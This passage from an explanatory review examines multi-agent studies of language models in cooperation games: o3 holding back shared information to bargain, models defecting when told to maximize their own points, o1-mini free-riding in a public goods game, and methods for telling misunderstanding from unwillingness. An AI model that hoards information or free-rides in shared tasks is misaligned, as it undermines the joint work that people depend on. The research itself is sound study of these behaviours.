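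o3 may also have misunderstood the rules. In one note, it planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need". But sending a piece of information didn't mean losing it. The printed prompt told agents to "transfer" information and didn't mention that senders kept a copy, although an agent could have noticed this from its own list. An agent that thinks it's giving something away has a reason to bargain.

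Bargaining could also make sense for an agent that understood the rules but expected others to share only in return for something. An agent loses nothing by sending information in a single exchange, but if it always shares, it gives up leverage it might need later. Yadav and colleagues ensured that agents lost nothing immediately by helping, but did not control what agents expected from one another.

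Two further experiments tested fixes for the failures. Paying agents $1,000 for each piece they shared, a tenth of the value of a task, nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100. Telling it to request what it needed, send what others asked for and submit at once raised its output only to 63. This is the best evidence that o3 mainly lacked a reason to share. Yet GPT-5 mini, which had a similar pattern in the table, gained more from the instructions (99%) than from the payment (75%). Neither change isolates one cause, since the instructions also told unwilling agents to share, and the payment also signalled to confused agents that sharing mattered.

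The researchers found almost no correlation (0.16) across the eight models between performance and general capability, measured by ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so more capable models could be much better at this task, much worse or no different. A correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant.

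The more capable o3 reached 17% of the optimum and o3-mini reached 50%, a gap much larger than the variation between runs. A more capable model can therefore do worse in a particular setting, but one pair of models can't establish a trend. All eight models date from 2025, and each worked only with copies of itself.

### When defecting pays

In the opposite case, agents understand the incentives and defect because of them. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) told models to maximize their own points in four one-round games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning) and Qwen3 30B defected almost every time, but the older GPT-4o did not.

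Defecting was the correct response to the models' instructions in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, where it earns more whatever the others do. These results therefore don't show whether the models understood their partners. They also don't show a selfish disposition, because the prompt gave the models the selfish goal.

Except in the public goods game, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, but not necessarily out of kindness. In some cases it recognised which move was always better but still randomised its choice to "stay unpredictable". Cooperation can be as hard to interpret as defection. The accommodating sellers in the car negotiations were another example of this.

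The researchers then added four mechanisms that can give even selfish players a reason to cooperate. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulated population in which models that score well become more common.

| Mechanism | How it works | All six models equally common | After selection |
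|---|---|---|---|
| None | One round, no agreements | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | The same players meet again with 80% probability | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation | Players meet new partners and see their records | 23–32% | Not calculated |
| Mediation | A third party plays for those who delegate to it | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | Players agree on payments that depend on their moves | 80% | 100% |

A contract can remove the need to predict the partner. In this study's prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation earns each player 2 points and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner 0. If the players agree to a contract that makes a lone defector give its partner 2 points, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whether the partner cooperates or defects. A selfish agent should therefore cooperate whatever it believes about its partner.

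The high score with contracts suggests that most of these models could cooperate and had defected earlier because defecting benefited them. Reputation requires more knowledge of others, since an agent has to judge how future partners will react to its record. The models mentioned uncertainty about other players in 58% of their explanations under reputation. They also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record yet. This looks more like a failure to understand partners than selfishness, although contracts also differ from reputation in being enforceable.

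Tewolde and colleagues also report that GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 often didn't hunt stag in a stag hunt. Selfishness can't explain this, because neither player gains by deserting a partner who hunts stag. The models may not have expected their partners to hunt stag, or may have failed to identify the better outcome.

### Free-riding without a stated goal

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave models a public goods game without telling them what to aim for. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a shared pool, which grew by 60% and was then divided equally. Agents could join either a group whose members could reward or punish one another or a group without these sanctions. If all seven were in the same group, an agent got back only 0.23 tokens for each token it contributed.

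The researchers counted a contribution of 5 tokens or fewer as free-riding. By this measure, o1-mini free-rode in 69% of its decisions and o1-preview in 51%, while GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B never did. In one round, o1-mini wrote that the others had been contributing about 10 tokens and that giving nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff". Its account of the others was accurate, and it correctly identified the contribution that would maximize its payoff in that round.

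The plan to free-ride did badly over the whole game. o1-mini's agents averaged 39.8 tokens a round, about what they would have earned if nobody had ever contributed, while GPT-4o's averaged 48.1. The other players were copies of o1-mini and could reason the same way, so their contributions collapsed. An agent that free-rides may therefore have calculated one round correctly but failed to predict how others would react.

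Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models struggle to cooperate, but their evidence that reasoning is the cause is limited. All of the reasoning models came from OpenAI, and o3-mini never free-rode at its medium reasoning setting. They ran o1-preview and o3-mini's high setting only once each. In *CoopEval*, models that didn't use reasoning also defected once the prompt told them to maximize their own points.

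### Betting on the partner's next move

Making agents predict one another is a more direct way to look for misunderstanding. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) suggest that each agent "bet" on what the others will do next, while a separate monitor compares its bets with what happens. For instance, an agent managing a shop's stock would predict whether the agent that sets prices is about to lower them. Reid and colleagues treat frequent errors as a sign of deficient theory of mind, but don't report any tests of the method.

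Bets work better if agents give probabilities, because the two agents in the stag hunt example, which put the chance of stag at 0.6 and 0.9, would place the same bet. A standard way to score probabilities is to square the difference between the stated probability and the result, counting stag as 1 and hare as 0. If the true chance is 0.9, the better-informed agent's average penalty is

0.9 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.09,

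while the other agent's is 0.18. Even a perfect forecaster gets a penalty here because the partner is not fully predictable, so a poor score means little without knowing how predictable the partner was.

Two agents can be stuck in mutual defection because they misunderstand each other, even though each correctly predicts that the other will defect. A test for misunderstanding would therefore also need each agent's predictions of how its partner would respond to each possible move, and the agent would have to make its less usual move often enough to check them.

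An agent can also predict its partner's moves correctly and still play badly, as Mixtral did against partners that always made the same move. Asking for a prediction may change the behaviour researchers want to explain. GPT-4 began taking turns only after it had to predict its partner's choice. Asking in a separate conversation avoids this problem, but the agent may then form a different belief from the one it acts on in the game.

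Reid and colleagues describe measuring disposition by having agents choose between outcomes that favour themselves and outcomes that favour the group. If the other agents make no moves, a selfish choice can't come from mispredicting them. But it may still reflect the prompt rather than the agent's disposition, and an agent that shares points generously in a questionnaire may not do so in a game.

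### Identifying a strategy from past moves

Researchers can also infer the rule behind an agent's moves. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on artificial games between players that each followed one of four rules: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and win-stay-lose-shift, which repeats a move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. The classifier identified the rules with about 94% accuracy when 5% of moves were random errors. They then applied it to prisoner's dilemma games between language models and kept only labels with at least 90% confidence. For GPT-4o, the most common label was win-stay-lose-shift, at 34%, and only 10% of labels were always defect.

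The 94% figure applies only to artificial players that followed one of the four rules. A language model may follow none of them, but the classifier still has to assign it one. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, found that most games didn't exactly match any single rule. About 95% of the tit-for-tat labels and 97% of the win-stay-lose-shift labels were assigned to play that fitted none of the four. The models included Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok 4.20.

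Different rules can also produce identical records when both players cooperate throughout. Researchers can distinguish the four rules below by scripting the partner to defect in rounds 5 and 7 and cooperate in all others.

| The agent's rule | Round 6 | Round 7 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Tit-for-tat | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |
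| Win-stay-lose-shift | Defects | Defects | Cooperates |
| Trigger | Defects | Defects | Defects |

A single defection isn't enough to distinguish Trigger from win-stay-lose-shift, so GPT-4's refusal to cooperate again after one fits both rules. Under win-stay-lose-shift, it would have kept defecting because defecting against a cooperator kept earning it a high payoff.

Correctly classifying an agent's strategy doesn't explain why the agent follows it. An agent may always defect because it thinks its partner is hostile, because it has been told to maximize its own points, or because it wants to finish ahead. Classification can narrow down what the agent will do next, but finding the cause requires changing the agent's information, payoffs, or goal.

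### Can skill and disposition be separated?

The best evidence for separating misunderstanding from unwillingness comes from Affonso, who gave 25 models the rules and the history of play and asked them for a choice. Their coordination scores were fairly similar, from 0.62 to 0.85 on a scale where 1 is best, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. If cooperation depended mainly on strategic skill, the cooperation rates should have varied less.

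Cooperation fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o mini to 1.5% with the newer GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% with the newer Gemini 3 Flash. General progress in ability can't easily explain both changes, so training probably affects disposition separately from ability. But Affonso measured coordination in different games and didn't test different stated goals at scale.

The main objection is that a model's goals often come from its prompt, so its "disposition" may be little more than its response to the wording. GPT-4o never free-rode in the public goods game whose prompt stated no goal, but it free-rode about 80% of the time in *CoopEval*, where the prompt told it to maximize its own points. The two games also differed in length, group size and sanctions, so the stated goal may not explain the whole difference.

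Changes that shouldn't matter can have large effects too. Han and colleagues multiplied all the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma by the same number, which leaves the best strategy unchanged. Grok 4.20 cooperated from 27% to 91% of the time, depending on the scale.

Their results for assigned personalities are stranger. Qwen3 235B cooperated far more when its prompt included "You are selfish" than when it included "You are cooperative". The difference was 68 percentage points across the larger payoff scales and 91 across the two smallest. Han and colleagues don't identify a cause, but misreading the payoffs could produce exactly this reversal. Their numbers were penalties that the agents had to minimise:

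| Penalties (agent, partner) | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| Agent defects | 0, 10 | 6, 6 |

A model that mistook the penalties for rewards would see a prisoner's dilemma with the moves swapped. The move labelled "cooperates" would seem to earn it more whatever its partner did, but both players would seem better off if both defected. A selfish model would then choose what the researchers count as cooperation, and a cooperative one would choose defection. The Arabic and Chinese prompts even included an instruction to maximize a reward. A model that seems perversely disposed may therefore have failed to understand the game.

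Skill and disposition also affect each other. Claude Opus 4.6 usually returned cooperation and rarely forgave defection, so its willingness to cooperate depended on its view of its partner. An agent with no interest in helping has less reason to work out what its partner needs, so it may look less skilled than it is.

These objections rule out treating one cooperation rate as a fixed trait of a model, but the distinction between misunderstanding and unwillingness can still be useful. Researchers can change an agent's knowledge and its stated goal separately. Each result describes a model with a particular prompt in a particular game, so a developer would have to repeat the test with the goals its agents will actually receive.
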